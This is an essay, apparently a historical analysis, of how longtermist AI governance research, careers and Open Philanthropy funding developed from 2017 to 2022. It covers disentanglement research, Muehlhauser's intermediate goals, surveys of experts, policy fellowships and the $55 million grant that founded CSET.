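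They also predicted that as such a field develops, the total value of research at each level would follow an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, partly because somebody has to do the disentangling. It speeds up as each successful project raises several new questions worth answering, then slows again when the big questions have been solved or have proved intractable. They believed that strategy research on existential risk was still near the bottom of its curve, so they wanted donors to fund more of it. They offered the curve as a model, without data to show that other fields had followed it. If they were right, strategy research should have visibly sped up over the next few years.

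A commenter named Max doubted this. He agreed that research had produced the main ideas about existential risk, but he thought this type of research had already found nearly all the big, priority-changing considerations it could reliably find. He said that his prediction differed from the authors' and that they could prove him wrong by delivering valuable results within a few years. They replied that they hoped to do so sooner, though foundational work might need time.

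Convergence's later posts don't settle the matter in its favour. *Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020) divided the activity into parts. Years later, Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory* still argued for a high-level account of how humanity could reduce existential risk from AI to a negligible level. Both posts are mostly about how to do strategy, and would have been little help to a reader looking for a policy to support.

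Rozendal and colleagues recognised that their recommendation could do harm. Strategy researchers might overstate the uncertainty and hold back careful people while less careful ones took the lead. Other actors might also adopt premature national AI policies, in which case it could be right to step in and limit the damage. In the comments, Rozendal gave up part of the argument against engaging with governments early. The article had said that uncertainty makes interacting with one's environment less worthwhile, because doing so may backfire. He now thought "affecting" or "changing" would have been a better word, since watching a system from inside can teach a great deal at little risk. This view was close to that of the commenter with medical experience who had replied to Flynn.

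Two days after the article appeared, a reader asked on the EA Forum how people would define "disentanglement research", a term then nearly two years old. Three of the four answers quoted earlier definitions, including Flynn's and one by Helen Toner, a policy researcher, who had called it "structuring concrete agendas out of an amorphous blob of worries". Toner's phrase describes what Dafoe had done fairly well. But nobody in the thread pointed to a finished example, which a reader of Flynn's post had asked for in 2017.

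### Muehlhauser's assessment in 2021

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, gave the most detailed progress report in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (July 2021). He was interested in what he called intermediate goals, which are nearer aims, such as tighter regulation of AI, that people pursue because they expect them to make transformative AI turn out better. After spending hundreds of hours over several years discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, he reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue".

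The veterans also disagreed on questions more basic than policy, including whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with roughly existing methods, and which routes to catastrophe were most likely. Muehlhauser thought there might be even less consensus than a few years before, and suggested this was partly because there were more veterans and therefore more views.

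He named three bottlenecks:

- **People.** Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. He started from an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40% put the long-term future first, which gives 2,600, and called it "a few thousand".
- **Clarity about goals.** If funders had known which goals were good, they could have paid anyone who was pursuing them effectively, longtermist or not.
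- **Research that others could do.** It was hard to define projects that would help to clarify the goals even if the researchers did not think about the problem as longtermists. People with different concerns tend to approach the same question from different angles.

The third bottleneck is the most relevant to Flynn's plan, because four years later the field's main funder still found it hard to write questions that ordinary researchers could work on. The bottlenecks also reinforced one another. The shortage of longtermists would have mattered less if outsiders could have done the research, but they could not do so until a longtermist had specified the projects.

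A few goals were exceptions and seemed clearly worth pursuing, such as particular lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that complex AI systems are safe and secure. This list is hardly longer than Flynn's in 2017.

Muehlhauser also named the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative. One group of studies concerned AI timelines (forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive) and included OpenAI's work on how language models improve with size and computing power, as well as Open Philanthropy's own reports on timelines and economic growth. The other two items were research on semiconductor supply chains by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which works out what an economy run by emulated human minds would be like.

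Only Hanson's book comes close to disentanglement in Flynn's sense, and it came out in 2016, a year before his post. The timelines research was mostly measurement and forecasting, and the supply-chain studies were ordinary policy research on an existing industry. Muehlhauser thought some recent work had added a little clarity, but not enough to show which goals were robustly good. He had tried to do such research himself, and he recommended that most people who wanted to try it first study many subjects, talk at length to veterans, and work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both.

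His testimony deserves considerable weight because few people had spent so long asking, but it is one person's impression of conversations he did not count or publish. He also cautioned that a lack of consensus does not always mean a lack of clarity, and that Open Philanthropy could spend heavily on a goal without every expert agreeing. But he believed that the disagreement in this field did reflect real uncertainty.

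### Hilton's reply

Sam Hilton, who had worked on helping governments make long-term decisions, agreed that the field lacked clear intermediate goals. He was surprised to hear that people had tried hard to find them. He thought this work was highly neglected and reasonably tractable, and gave three reasons.

He had read longtermist research and found impressive forecasting, but almost none of the basic steps he knew from other fields that plan far ahead, such as forestry and risk management. He would have expected lists of plausible goals, consensus-building exercises, scenario planning and tabletop games. While planning a project of his own, he had also asked people at GovAI, CSET and other organisations about gaps in research. They told him "time and time again" that nobody was doing policy research, by which he meant setting intermediate goals and working out which policies would achieve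 them. This overlaps with the missing step Jade Leung had noticed in Flynn's scheme in 2017.

Hilton's last reason was that he had found such goals fairly easily himself. One was that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions if a critical moment came. The specific policies he derived from this goal were that governments should make sure there are clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy software and AI, and that experts should lead any AI regulation, which should specify outcomes. He said he would be surprised if longtermists who looked into it disagreed with the goal or thought the policies failed to advance it.

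Muehlhauser conceded that not much of this work was going on at any given time, but said that a fair amount had been done over the years and never published. It had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. People did not even agree on goals like Hilton's. Muehlhauser added that in some cases they thought making governments better informed would not be very important or decisive, rather than that it would be harmful.

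That distinction matters for the advice to hold back. Not knowing whether a policy would help or harm is a reason to keep quiet about it, but if the policy is probably good and just unlikely to be decisive, the main argument against working on it is that other work may do more good. Muehlhauser did not say how many of the veterans' objections were of this milder kind, but if many were, the list of safe proposals could have been longer than Flynn's.

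The unpublished work is also difficult to assess. It may have been careful work that ran into a hard problem, or private documents that no good critic had read. Hilton asked to see more of it published, and klevanoff had argued in 2017 that publication would let critics improve such work.

### What the surveys found

Some of the groundwork that Hilton had found missing appeared over the next year and a half. In *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* (2022), Matthijs Maas set out 15 perspectives, the assumptions behind them, and the actions that follow from them. He started from the premise that the community lacked strategic clarity.

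Open Philanthropy then commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders. In October and November 2022, its researchers sent questions to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. The researchers asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and what other goals they would suggest. They also asked for each respondent's "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which the respondent thought humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. Two further questions covered the risk of existential catastrophe and the date of transformative AI.

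The public announcement gave no levels of agreement on any of the 53 goals. Two researchers, posting on the forum as MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), put a summary of the results in a folder that readers had to request access to, with rules on what they could share. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he now weighed the risks and benefits differently, but the sharing rules remained. The most systematic attempt to measure agreement on goals was therefore slow to enter public debate. It had also aged quickly. One author commented that Rethink Priorities had run the survey before the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which helped to open several "policy windows", and that readers might find odd omissions.

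*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a second survey, which had a narrower question and a much clearer result. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. A majority supported 49 of them, and on average 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should adopt a given practice. Support reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit models, restricting how people may use them, and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Garfinkel co-wrote the paper, and Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, was among the participants it named.

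These results are compatible with Muehlhauser's. Respondents could support every practice without deciding whether AI should advance faster or slower, which is harder to agree on than whether a company should test its product. The survey also covered what companies should do, not what a legislature should require. But it does show that people with very different expectations about the future could agree on a fairly long list of precautions. Testing for dangerous capabilities seems to help in most scenarios, and the experts agreed on it without first settling on the taxonomy Garfinkel had wanted.

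Muehlhauser was readier to make proposals by April 2023. He recalled his earlier doubts and wrote that "much has changed since then". *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) included licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, independent testing, incident reporting and clearer liability for developers. He did not credit the change to any one piece of research, but said that many people had been asking him for ideas after the recent advances in AI. He warned that any of the twelve might be harmful.

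Muehlhauser's footnotes show that he meant the warning. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip manufacturing and AI research. Newer analyses had since persuaded him that these were probably slightly harmful because they might bring transformative AI sooner, though he said that more analysis could change his mind back. He thought that even government funding for alignment research, the safest item on Flynn's list, could speed up AI capabilities more than safety if the government defined the research too loosely.

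Other people were publishing proposals too. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list last updated in July 2023, has 18 dated entries in its main section on government policy, and 11 of them are from 2023. Reading lists favour recent work, so this probably exaggerates the change, but it fits Muehlhauser's account.

### Hard questions or too few people

Progress was slow before 2023. The questions may have been impossible to settle by thinking about them, in which case more researchers would have made little difference. Or they may have been manageable, but hardly anyone worked on them.

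The best evidence for the first explanation is that views did not converge after veterans talked for hundreds of hours and several people wrote private analyses. Agreement may have declined as the group grew. The research that Muehlhauser found useful mostly brought in new facts about chips and computing power. Some of the disputed questions also depended on facts that did not exist yet, such as how well alignment methods would work on systems nobody had built. Forecasts were a poor substitute because, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues, neither AI experts nor forecasters have reliably predicted developments in the field. Muehlhauser also found consensus harder to reach in AI than in biosecurity, where longtermists were working on pandemics that at least resemble past ones.

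The small size of the field supports the second explanation. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that about 60 researchers worldwide worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term, including everyone from those studying abstract strategy to those drafting specific policies. Hilton's contacts told him that policy research was not happening, and Muehlhauser largely accepted this. It also seems unlikely that the field had run out of useful thinking to do, because it took until late 2022 for someone to ask a hundred informed people for their views on 53 candidate goals. That survey required little more than a questionnaire and could have been done in 2018.

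The explanations seem to apply to different questions. The first explanation is more convincing for the broadest ones, such as whether slower progress is safer. Some years later, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues still maintained in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the choice of policy goals depends heavily on one's high-level view of how the transition could go well. For such questions, *q* in the earlier toy model, the chance that research reveals the answer in time, was probably low, so waiting for answers was unwise unless delay did little harm.

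For the practical questions, the shortage of people explains more. When Muehlhauser published his twelve ideas, experts had begun drafting most of them, but he knew of none detailed enough for a government to adopt immediately. Someone designing a system for reporting AI incidents, for example, has to decide what counts as an incident, who must report it and which agency keeps the records. Aviation regulators had answered similar questions long before, and a few policy researchers could have started on the AI versions in 2018 without knowing when transformative AI would arrive.

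## Where people went, 2017 to 2022

Flynn had told most of his readers to build career capital and take influential positions. For details he referred them to 80,000 Hours, which he said was trying out a specialist career coach for the area. By January 2019, the organization had hired Niel Bowerman as its in-house specialist on AI policy careers and was inviting interested Americans to get in touch.

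### Learn first, propose later

In its career profile on long-term AI policy and strategy, 80,000 Hours told newcomers to spend their first few years learning about the issues and how government works, meeting the main people in the field and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It explained that the subject is complicated and that people can easily make things worse by accident, citing the unilateralist's curse. It also repeated Flynn's view that the field needed disentanglement research. All of this was still in the profile at the end of 2021.

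The profile was less demanding than Flynn's post in that its advice covered only the first few years of a career, whereas Flynn wanted people to hold back most proposals until the strategic picture was clear, however long that took. Someone who joined a congressional office in 2018 could have followed the profile and still been promoting bills by 2022. On a strict reading of Flynn's post, they would have been waiting, because the veterans Muehlhauser consulted still did not agree on goals.

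80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) made a longer case for going into government. Bowerman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he wrote it because people asked him surprisingly often why the American government mattered for the long-term effects of AI and how to get a job there. The article drew on conversations with three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several outside advisers, AI researchers and people at foundations. Its acknowledgements included Flynn, Dafoe, Muehlhauser and Toner, so the advice came partly from the same small circle as before. It concluded that "a significant number of people" should build expertise in American policy on the long-term effects of AI. 80,000 Hours later added a notice to Brundage's 2017 guide directing US citizens to the newer article.

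Bowerman thought the government would probably get involved in developing or controlling advanced AI, if only because the armed forces rely on a technological lead. He also thought it employed very few people who understood the subject. To show that individuals could matter, the article divided the discretionary federal budget among officials at each level. In 2019 that budget was about $1.2 trillion, or $100 million for each of the roughly 12,000 senior executives and political appointees. 80,000 Hours admitted that this involves a lot of double counting. Most of the mid-level and senior officials it interviewed could also describe a large benefit they had achieved, such as saving hundreds of millions of dollars, but it had not been able to check their stories.

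The same officials said they had more often done good by stopping accidentally harmful policies than by starting good ones. This helps the case for taking a job before having any proposals, since someone without proposals can still recognise a bad idea. But a department full of careful people who object quickly will also block some good policies.

The article said there was room for hundreds of people, based on a rough calculation. At least 20 senior offices would probably be involved, so at least 20 senior officials ought to understand advanced AI. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, about 200 people need to enter the field. Both inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the 20 who rise will end up in the 20 offices that matter, which the article warned were hard to predict. If only half of them landed in the right offices, about 400 people would have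 to enter.

It also described drawbacks. The most likely result for any one person was little social impact, because they would have to be in the right office at the right time and know what to do. Governments were so unpredictable that even an influential official might not know how to do good, except by stopping obviously bad things. Much of the work on the way up would have nothing to do with AI. Serving as one party's appointee could hurt a person's chances under the other, and ambitious officials often worked up to 80 hours a week for much less than companies paid.

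80,000 Hours thought a policy job at a leading AI company was probably a better start for people who could get one. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, seemed to disagree. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he was keener to see people enter government than join OpenAI because, he said, OpenAI already had many people thinking about the long term and governments had few. Bowerman agreed that many more people should go into government.

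The usual route started with a good master's or law degree, followed by a fellowship. Bowerman recommended the Presidential Management Fellowship for people with advanced degrees, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) fellowships that Brundage had suggested in 2017, and TechCongress for people with a few years' experience in large technology companies. The article also suggested think tanks and congressional staff work, which it preferred to a graduate-entry federal job. It included advice from officials that the fastest way to advance was to find someone who was rising quickly, win their trust and become indispensable to them. Foreigners had fewer options because some of the best long-term posts were open only to Americans.

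80,000 Hours revised the article in July 2023. The 2019 summary referred to "roles that may one day allow" people to work on the most relevant areas of AI policy, and the revision cut "one day".

Wiblin recorded the podcast in February 2019, on the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. He asked Clark, Brundage and the philosopher Amanda Askell, who all worked at OpenAI by then, whether AI policy was still in its "disentanglement phase". None of them thought that phase was over. Brundage said that researchers who treated AI policy as a problem of collective action and trust already had fairly tangible problems to work on, but that others might reject this framing. Askell thought researchers had disentangled some problems much more than others.

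Clark gave a reason to doubt Flynn's view that the bottleneck would eventually clear. He said that a new government, company or billionaire took an interest in AI every month, and that he and his colleagues had to adjust their plan slightly each time. If he was right, the questions were changing while people tried to answer them, and anyone waiting for a settled strategy might wait indefinitely.

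### The limits on hiring

Many people wanted to work at EA organisations, which had few posts. In 2017 Flynn warned applicants that FHI's capacity was limited. 80,000 Hours later wrote in its profile that, until recently, research had been very hard to enter without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so people in the field. By the end of 2021 some organisations had begun to take on junior researchers. 80,000 Hours advised people who could not get a research job to keep building expertise or to consider policy posts, which it thought could absorb hundreds of people.

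80,000 Hours had helped to raise expectations by writing about "talent gaps" since 2015, which some readers took to mean that any able person could get a job. In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (November 2018), 80,000 Hours admitted that the confusion was "partly our fault". AI work was short of particular kinds of people: machine-learning researchers who understood safety, operations staff who could run small non-profits, researchers who could do disentanglement, and people with the expertise and career capital to hold influential government posts.

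The rarer the skills an employer needs, the worse a generally talented applicant's chances may be. 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. Even an organisation three times as keen to hire would accept only 3% to 30%. Shortages could also end quickly. Some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now attracted so many good applicants that employers could not tell which were best. This was a problem for Flynn's plan, because employers mostly described their needs for the next year, while anyone investing in career capital had to guess what the field would need in 5 to 20 years.

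Three months later, a forum member writing under a pseudonym published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which lists 20 applications and no offers. The writer had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the writer guessed that including the time spent finding and choosing jobs would roughly double that. The longest application, to FHI's Research Scholars Programme, took 50 hours and ended in rejection after a second work test. Two applications for project-manager jobs at FHI, one of them with GovAI, took 10 hours each and ended after the final interview.

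The list is unusually precise, but it covers only one person. The writer withdrew from three of the 20 processes, one of the others was for a grant, and another ended with the organisation hiring nobody. Many of the posts were in biosecurity or in running EA organisations. None was in government, which both Flynn and 80,000 Hours were recommending by then. Government may not have been a realistic option for the writer, who gave up on one American job because of visa problems. The writer said that, had they known the odds, they would have chosen applications more carefully and explored other careers sooner.

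A commenter on the same post tracked their time in 2018 and found they had spent at least 220 hours on changing career, including about 101 on particular applications. FHI accepted them for the Research Scholars Programme after 30 hours' work. They wrote that they could afford this only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could always move back in with their parents. Another commenter said that this way of recruiting strongly favoured privileged applicants. Open Philanthropy paid people for its work tests partly for this reason, but the post's writer was paid in only four of the 20 processes.

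### Waiting for "AI crunch time"

Muehlhauser's advice in July 2021 was much like Flynn's but more detailed. Because the field lacked strategic clarity, he thought one good option was to build credibility over many years of service in order to have influence later, while continuing to study how to use that influence. He wanted people to be ready for what he called "AI crunch time", a period of between 1 and 20 years in which people would make the decisions that mattered most for transformative AI. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He guessed that many of the decisions would be made by technology and national-security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, by AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps by semiconductor makers. He did not argue for these guesses, and added that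 many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time began.

Someone who took this advice at 25 in 2021 would be 29 at the start of the earliest crunch time in that range, and probably a junior official with little credibility. At the start of the latest, they would be 64 and close to retiring. The plan works best for a crunch time near the middle of the range. For an early one, it would have been more useful to interest people who were already senior, or to write proposals they could use.

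Muehlhauser also thought that working in or near government would teach people about the incentives and constraints officials face, which would help them contribute to strategy. This gave people something useful to do while they waited, much as the commenter with medical experience had suggested to Flynn.

### Placements in Washington

Muehlhauser suggested the Technology Policy Fellowship, which his employer, Open Philanthropy, was starting, to people who might want a career in American policy but knew little about it. Applications closed on 15 September 2021. The fellowship offered training, mentoring and a fully funded placement of 6 or 12 months in Washington, with the chance of a second term. People with several years' experience could go to the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, and recent graduates could become junior fellows at think tanks.

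The selectors wanted people who were suited to policy work, had some experience with technology, and sufficiently shared Open Philanthropy's longtermist priorities. They gave communication skills and temperament more weight than knowledge of how Congress works, which they thought they could teach fairly easily. When asked how the scheme differed from TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships, Open Philanthropy mentioned its particular interest in applicants who shared its focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

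Open Philanthropy hoped that some fellows would stay in government or policy and others would take what they had learned to technology firms or EA organisations. It also wanted more "translators" who could move between communities such as research and policy. The programme was consistent with Flynn's advice, since it helped people into influential institutions and its announcement did not name any policies they should promote.

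Open Philanthropy placed its first 15 fellows in the summer of 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Seven of the AI fellows went to think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment, two to the Senate, and one to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the whole group, or about $191,000 a fellow. The total included grants to some of the hosts and other costs of running the program.

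Almost five years after Flynn's post, the programme put three people to work on AI inside the federal government. At ten AI fellows a year, it would take 20 years to supply the 200 entrants in 80,000 Hours' calculation, though people could also enter through the older fellowships or apply for jobs directly. The first group does not seem to have been made up of people waiting for a chance to enter AI policy. One AI fellow had worked at GovAI and another at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group close to EA, but the others' biographies list employers such as Nvidia, Salesforce and the American Psychological Association. Some of them may have read 80,000 Hours for years, since the selectors were looking for people who shared the funder's concerns, but the biographies do not mention it.

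### Flynn's own path

Flynn followed a version of his own advice. In these years he moved closer to government but did not work in it. His Brookings author page describes him as the founding assistant director of GovAI and a research fellow at CSET, the Georgetown University think tank set up with Open Philanthropy funding. He remained affiliated with GovAI.

Helen Toner also joined the think tank CSET, but by a longer route. She worked in consulting, at the charity evaluator GiveWell and at Open Philanthropy, then moved to Beijing to learn about AI in China, a kind of expertise that Flynn had asked for in 2017. When CSET started, its founders recruited her to help build it.

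FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* covers ten people who were leaving the Research Scholars Programme, two of whom did not want to announce their plans. Of the other eight, one was about to become a research analyst at CSET while studying part-time for a master's in security studies at Georgetown, a degree that 80,000 Hours recommended. Another was joining Oxford's new institute for ethics in AI, and a third was staying at FHI to work on biotechnology. CSET let people like these do policy research near government without first spending years as junior officials.

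### Advice or a shortage of jobs?

The only firm figures on where people went are for small groups, such as the 15 fellows and the ten departing scholars. The two applicants also kept records of their hours. Most of the larger claims rest on recollection or judgement. Flynn was speaking from his experience of recruitment when he said that most talented people could not contribute directly. 80,000 Hours inferred that the government lacked AI skills from conversations with officials and speeches at conferences. In the revised version of its article, 80,000 Hours says it has helped "many people" move into policy careers but doesn't give a number. None of this shows how many people took a government job because of the advice, or how many had a proposal and kept it to themselves.

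The effect of the advice is also hard to separate from that of the job shortage. The person who failed to get 20 jobs wanted to start work immediately, not wait for strategic clarity, but organisations with few places chose someone else. If FHI and neighbouring organisations could have hired five times as many people, more policy research would probably have appeared whatever Flynn had written, since he never told researchers to hold off.

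People who did enter government might have proposed little in any case. 80,000 Hours warned that officials sometimes have to carry out plans they disagree with, and that most of their work has little effect on the final decision. A junior congressional aide who promoted no AI bills between 2019 and 2022 may have been following the profile's advice, or may have lacked the influence to promote any. The advice probably mattered more for established researchers and others who could have published a draft law or started a campaign.

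In 2023, 80,000 Hours still told people to build career capital first, but it now wrote that the world needed "more concrete proposals" and listed advocacy and lobbying as one of six kinds of useful work. It knew of few openings in advocacy and attributed this to the lack of a large public movement to reduce the risks of AI. But advocacy groups also need donors, and the largest donor in the field had spent years unsure which policies were worth supporting. The same caution therefore probably caused some of the shortage of jobs.

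## Where the money went, 2015 to 2022

The earliest grant on Open Philanthropy's list of AI governance work went to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, in 2015. The institute had invited proposals for research on keeping AI safe and useful, under a programme funded by Elon Musk. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* notes that the first round was open to new centres for policy and forecasting as well as to research projects. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* records that it added $1,186,000 so that the institute could accept more of the good proposals. Open Philanthropy later guessed that less than 35% of this money had supported governance.

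That guess comes from a footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote in December 2020. The footnote lists 37 grants the funder made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Muehlhauser sorted them into three groups by the share of the money he thought had gone to governance (under 35%, between 35% and 90%, and over 90%). He called these rough guesses and said they played no official role in budgeting. Twenty-two grants are in the over-90% group.

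| Year | Grants in the top group | Total value | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | none | |
| 2016 | 1 | $0.28 million | Robin Hanson's study of AI scenarios |
| 2017 | 3 | $2.10 million | Research at UCLA and Yale, Richard Danzig's work on technological risk |
| 2018 | 3 | $1.23 million | Dafoe's research at Oxford, Danzig's outreach, seminars in Washington |
| 2019 | 1 | $55.00 million | CSET |
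| 2020 | 14 | about $3.4 million | GovAI, scholarships, seminars, studies of AI testing, planning grants |

The amounts come from the individual grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A few amounts include small later revisions.

CSET got almost nine-tenths of roughly $62 million, and the other 21 grants shared about $7 million over five years. The number of grants jumped to 14 in 2020, but eight of them were for less than $120,000 each. Open Philanthropy paid the researcher Andrew Lohn $15,000 to write a paper on how robust machine-learning models are in safety-critical systems. It also gave $67,000 to a security centre at Stanford to explore possible projects on AI accidents and technological competition. Planning grants like this one funded work on what a larger grant might be for.

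The top group excludes Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Muehlhauser estimated the governance share of that grant at between 35% and 90%. The low end would be $10.5 million, five times the total of the three top-group grants that year.

Much of the early money paid for the kind of thinking that Flynn wanted. In 2016 Robin Hanson received $277,435 over three years to analyse how AI might develop (Open Philanthropy, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*). The following year Dafoe received $299,320 through Yale to pay for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences (Good Ventures, *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*). Open Philanthropy then gave Oxford about $430,000 for him to continue there. UCLA's law school received a larger grant of $1,536,222 for a fellowship, research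 and meetings (Open Philanthropy, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*).

The funder also paid people to talk to officials. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had drafted a manuscript on the risks that new technologies create for the American government. A $260,000 grant in 2017 let him revise and publish it through the Center for a New American Security, according to Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security*. He got $400,352 more in 2018 for outreach, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*. That year Open Philanthropy also spent $400,000 on AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, for congressional and executive-branch staff and some members of Congress. One aim was to "identify and empower influential experts".

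None of the 22 grants funded a campaign to pass a particular law. The closest was probably a $540,000 contract with WestExec, a consulting firm, for a report on how the Defense Department should gain assurance about its machine-learning systems. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* shows that the money covered both writing and distributing the report. So Open Philanthropy spent its money much as Flynn had advised people to work, supporting research and putting experts in front of officials but funding very few policy proposals.

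### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser attributed this pattern to the difficulty of knowing which intermediate goals would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might increase them by favouring developers in states with lower safety standards. Faster overall AI progress might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, but it would also leave less time to make powerful systems safe. A funder could therefore achieve its intermediate goal and still make the world worse, a problem he called sign uncertainty.

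Open Philanthropy used an example to show how the risk of doing harm reduces a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of the same success, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing nothing, its expected value falls to 20 units and each unit costs $50,000, even though success is twice as likely as harm.

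A funder that required at least one unit for every $40,000 would make the grant in the first case and refuse it in the second. Open Philanthropy had long set a demanding bar like this for its other work, but in 2020 it was still deciding where to set the bar for grants aimed at the long-run future. An outsider therefore could not have calculated whether a particular policy project would meet it.

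The same figures give a funder in this position a reason to spend on research. With the same chance of harm, the riskier grant's chance of success would have to rise from 40% to 60% to bring its expected value back to 40 units. But if someone could find out beforehand whether the grant would do harm, the funder could decline it in those cases, and the expected value would also return to 40. In this example, perfect information about the danger would be worth as much as the grant. The information might also apply to many other grants. As with the earlier toy model, this depends on research being able to find the answer.

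In Muehlhauser's arithmetic, declining the grant has a value of zero even if others will shape the policy instead, so the calculation doesn't account for the objection klevanoff had raised to Flynn's post. Muehlhauser described his method as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which can include such effects, but his example left them out.

He found sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in technical alignment grants, though he thought some of those had it too. He could not give a concrete list of worthwhile goals because his expectations were still changing a lot. One of the few goals he had come to trust was finding better ways to become highly confident that an advanced system is safe. The grants to Lohn and WestExec served that goal. Otherwise he favoured research that might identify more such goals, support for promising people, and better advice for governments and companies.

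Muehlhauser also listed work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, whether or not his employer had paid for it. The list included studies of possible mechanisms for cooperation on AI, writing on how to manage competition without accidents, and 80,000 Hours' career guides. He presumed that each had helped only very slightly, and in most cases he was not entirely sure that it had helped rather than harmed.

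### The $55 million for CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year grant of $55 million so that Georgetown University could set up CSET, which would begin with AI and security. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* sets out the funder's reasoning and worries. The idea came from CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* (2019). Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy told the magazine that he and his colleagues had noticed a lot of demand in Washington for advice on AI policy over the previous couple of years. The grant made up about half of the over $110 million that Open Philanthropy had by then given to work on AI risk.

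The case began with a forecast that if AI kept advancing quickly, people would call on governments to act more often, and decisions about funding or regulation could do a great deal of good or harm. The right decisions would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. It would therefore help to have well-informed people advising policymakers when the time came, even if nobody could yet say what the advice should be.

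Open Philanthropy also thought the existing advice was skewed. In the report *Technology Roulette*, which grew out of the Danzig grants, Danzig argued that national-security officials pursue technological superiority as if it were the same as security. A superior weapon can still have accidents, and it can draw rivals into an arms race or tempt them to strike first while they still can. Open Philanthropy hoped CSET would get officials to take these dangers seriously.

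Matheny himself was a large part of the argument. He had been an Assistant Director of National Intelligence and run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they respected him. He had also worked in global health for years and helped found the charity New Harvest, the kind of background that effective altruists admire. His team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Toner, who became director of strategy, had investigated the UCLA grant while at Open Philanthropy.

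Open Philanthropy's stated worries were much the same as Flynn's reasons for holding back proposals. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so it might be too early for anyone to give policymakers useful advice. Heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful, and CSET might bring it about merely by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. Open Philanthropy believed that CSET shared its interest in caution and would communicate carefully, and added that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

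#### How caution led to the largest grant

CSET's grant was about 36 times as large as the next biggest in the top group. This was compatible with the funder's fears, which concerned particular policies, because Open Philanthropy was not paying CSET to promote one. Good technical advice could be useful whether the right answer turned out to be more regulation or less, so a funder could be quite confident in its value without knowing which was right.

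Matheny's reputation also lowered the perceived chance of harm. In the funder's example, reducing that chance from 20% to 5%, with the chance of success unchanged, would raise the expected value from 20 units to 35. A director who knew how officials would react to a warning about AI could plausibly make that kind of difference. The length of the grant is a simpler explanation for much of its size, since people with secure careers won't join a new centre with only a year's funding. Open Philanthropy gave the long commitment as one reason the grant was so large.

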